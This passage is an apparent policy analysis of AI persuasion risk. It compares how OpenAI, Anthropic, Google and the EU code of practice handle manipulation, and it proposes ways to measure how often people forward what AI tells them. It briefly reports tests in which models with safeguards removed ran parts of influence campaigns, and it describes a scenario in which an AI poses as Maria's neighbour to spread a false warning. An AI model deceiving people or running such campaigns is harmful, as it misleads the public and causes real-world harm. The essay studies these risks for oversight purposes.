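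The field experiments on voting are strong evidence about how people vote, which is a different outcome from what they share. Voters in a general election usually know which party they prefer, and changing that preference is very hard. People may share a campaign's message without changing their views at all. In the AI petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore recruit many people to spread its message while changing few minds. The sceptics can reply that such a campaign would also change few votes, which is the outcome Simon and Altay mainly discuss.

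Simon and Altay found that the predicted disruption of the 2024 elections did not happen. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* likewise cites the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. But Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, suggests that more autonomous agents could sharply cut the cost of deceptive campaigns.

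Some evidence suggests that AI can now do more of the work of running an influence campaign. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether models could plan and run a campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards removed, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic added that they would still need substantial human direction. This supports the assumption that contacting people is taking less human effort, but it isn't evidence of a higher R.

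The sceptics have the better evidence on national elections, because dozens of field experiments on real voters count for more than surveys taken straight after a paid conversation. The sceptics' case is weaker for a sudden false claim about a bank, a vaccine or a water supply, because few of those experiments tested anything similar. Simon and Altay also limit their argument to broadly democratic countries.

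### What the companies and the EU cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the companies' own main rules for severe risks, have no category for persuasion. Both companies include one in separate documents designed to meet legal requirements, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (first published in December 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers persuasion as "harmful manipulation".

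The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with a large effect on the EU market or society. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can do this.

| Document | Version | Treatment of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 (April 2025), apparently still current | No category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Undated | A category without risk tiers |
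| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 (April 2026) | One exploratory threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 (July 2026) | No category |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 | A category within a tiered system |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | One of four risks that signatories must assess |

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, but dropped it from the April 2025 version. OpenAI explained that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research category, which has a lower status. According to Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought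 OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

The code of practice makes that harder for companies that sign it. Signatories must define measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, including at least one that the model has not reached. In its governance framework, OpenAI instead calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no tiers, although it does so for its other three risk categories. That is difficult to reconcile with the code. (The published framework is a summary, so a fuller version might include them.)

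OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also includes cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "from a single incident". A false warning that spreads through thousands of separate chats might cause serious harm that never looks like a single incident. The definition covers other severe harms too, but an assessor would have to decide how to add them up.

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises this language as too abstract and calls for the code to name specific threats to elections, such as AI-generated messages that discourage people from voting. More specific categories would help, but a list of what AI might generate would still leave out what Maria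 does with that content.

### Do the tests stop at the first conversation?

Google's threshold applies to models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model". Unlike Maria, Tom doesn't interact with the model. Google could still count him when it estimates the resulting harm, since the threshold also requires additional harm at a severe scale. But the wording doesn't require anyone to measure whether he believed Maria.

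Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach this threshold, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a gradual change in public opinion, but less so for a false warning that friends forward within hours. The framework also introduces lower thresholds for other risks, where a model might cause significant though not severe harm, but it has none for manipulation.

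Google DeepMind (2026) tested AI manipulation on people. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a conversation with an AI or a comparison without AI, and then recorded their attitudes again. They also measured behaviour, which is better than measuring attitudes alone. But the procedure ended with a debriefing, and its published outline doesn't include following up with participants' friends.

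Anthropic's tests focus on what its models will do for an operator. The company used 600 prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations about influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. These results suggest that safeguards can reduce the supply of campaign material, but simulated conversations can't show whether real people would share it. The results are from April and may also be out of date, because Anthropic has since released more capable models.

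OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand for this risk. That makes some sense, because onward sharing depends on friendships and platforms that no laboratory can fully imitate. But monitoring can miss this sharing too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A developer can detect such operations from requests to its model, but those requests don't show whether people forward the results to friends.

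The code of practice allows better tests, since companies can evaluate a model's effects as well as its capabilities. Its examples include studies with people and monitoring of social media. It also lists chain reactions among the features that can make a risk systemic, but none of these provisions requires a company to measure sharing between friends.

A test that stops at the first conversation misses more as R rises. In the scenarios, it would miss a quarter of all spreaders when R is 0.25 and nine-tenths when R is 0.9. A company could reasonably defend the simpler test if it had evidence that R was low, but none of the tests described here provides that evidence.

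### Why rules against fake accounts don't cover Maria

Meta bans "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", or organised manipulation that relies on fake accounts. Anthropic similarly defines influence operations by their use of fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. The AI system broke the rules when it posed as Maria's neighbour, but Maria didn't break them, because she uses her real name, believes what she writes and hides nothing.

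Stricter detection of coordinated accounts could still penalise her, for instance if she and 20 neighbours forwarded the same text on the same evening.

Governments have even less room to act against Maria. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has a stronger claim to protection than a deliberate liar. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that limits on AI-generated speech may also conflict with the amendment. Such limits wouldn't cover a message that Maria writes herself.

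Private platforms can set stricter rules, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. They can remove or label a dangerous falsehood no matter who posts it. They can also limit forwarding, which requires no judgement about the sender. Banning the people who spread it would be much harder to justify, because in the high-spread scenario it would punish half a million people for having been deceived.

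Sincere users are also the most likely to respond to a correction. If a notice from the water company reached a third of recipients in time and persuaded all of them, the number of spreaders would fall from 500,000 to 125,000 in the high-spread case, but only from about 66,700 to 60,000 in the low-spread case. Real corrections won't persuade everyone, so the actual reductions would be smaller.

### What to measure

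The most important missing measurement is how often people actually pass on what an AI system tells them. Researchers could study this without spreading anything false. An AI system could tell volunteers about a genuine product recall and give each of them a personal link to share. Other volunteers would get the same facts and their own links in a leaflet. The researchers could then count how many people in each group shared their link and with how many friends.

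Such an experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect a rise from 8% to 10% in the share of people who forward something, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That is about 20 times as many as the conspiracy experiment had for each model. Results for a true recall might also underestimate how often people share a false claim, since false stories on Twitter were more likely than true ones to get retweets.

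The same volunteers could help measure belief at the second step. Before the conversation, each would name a few friends who agree to answer a survey about several topics. Afterwards, researchers would ask all these friends what they had heard, what they believed and whether they had told anyone. They would need to include friends who heard nothing, because surveying only those who opened the link would make the message seem more persuasive and more contagious than it was.

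Assessments should also estimate R separately for each type of message, because people share a private health warning, a political appeal and a fake prize for very different reasons. For each type, platforms could publish the number of original messages and how many people passed them on at each step. The figures should include messages that nobody shared, because an estimate based only on famous cascades will always be close to 1. WhatsApp has already published the percentage fall in highly forwarded messages, so it can evidently compile some totals without reading what people write.

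AI companies could make their reports on disrupted operations more useful by stating how many people an operation contacted, how many replied and how many real users then repeated the claim. They would need a platform's help to get the last figure. Assessors could then replace the 5% in the scenarios with an estimate based on evidence.

Account removals offer another way to estimate R. Once a platform has deleted all of a campaign's accounts, new spreaders can come only from people who already have the message, unless the news media or another operator picks it up. Each round should then be R times the size of the last. After three rounds, an R of 0.25 would leave less than 2% of the original number, while an R of 0.9 would leave 73%. Platforms could count new posts of the claim by real users in the days after a removal and publish the results with the announcement. The count would miss most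 private messages, but it would help to distinguish a campaign that depended on its fake accounts from one that real users were sustaining.
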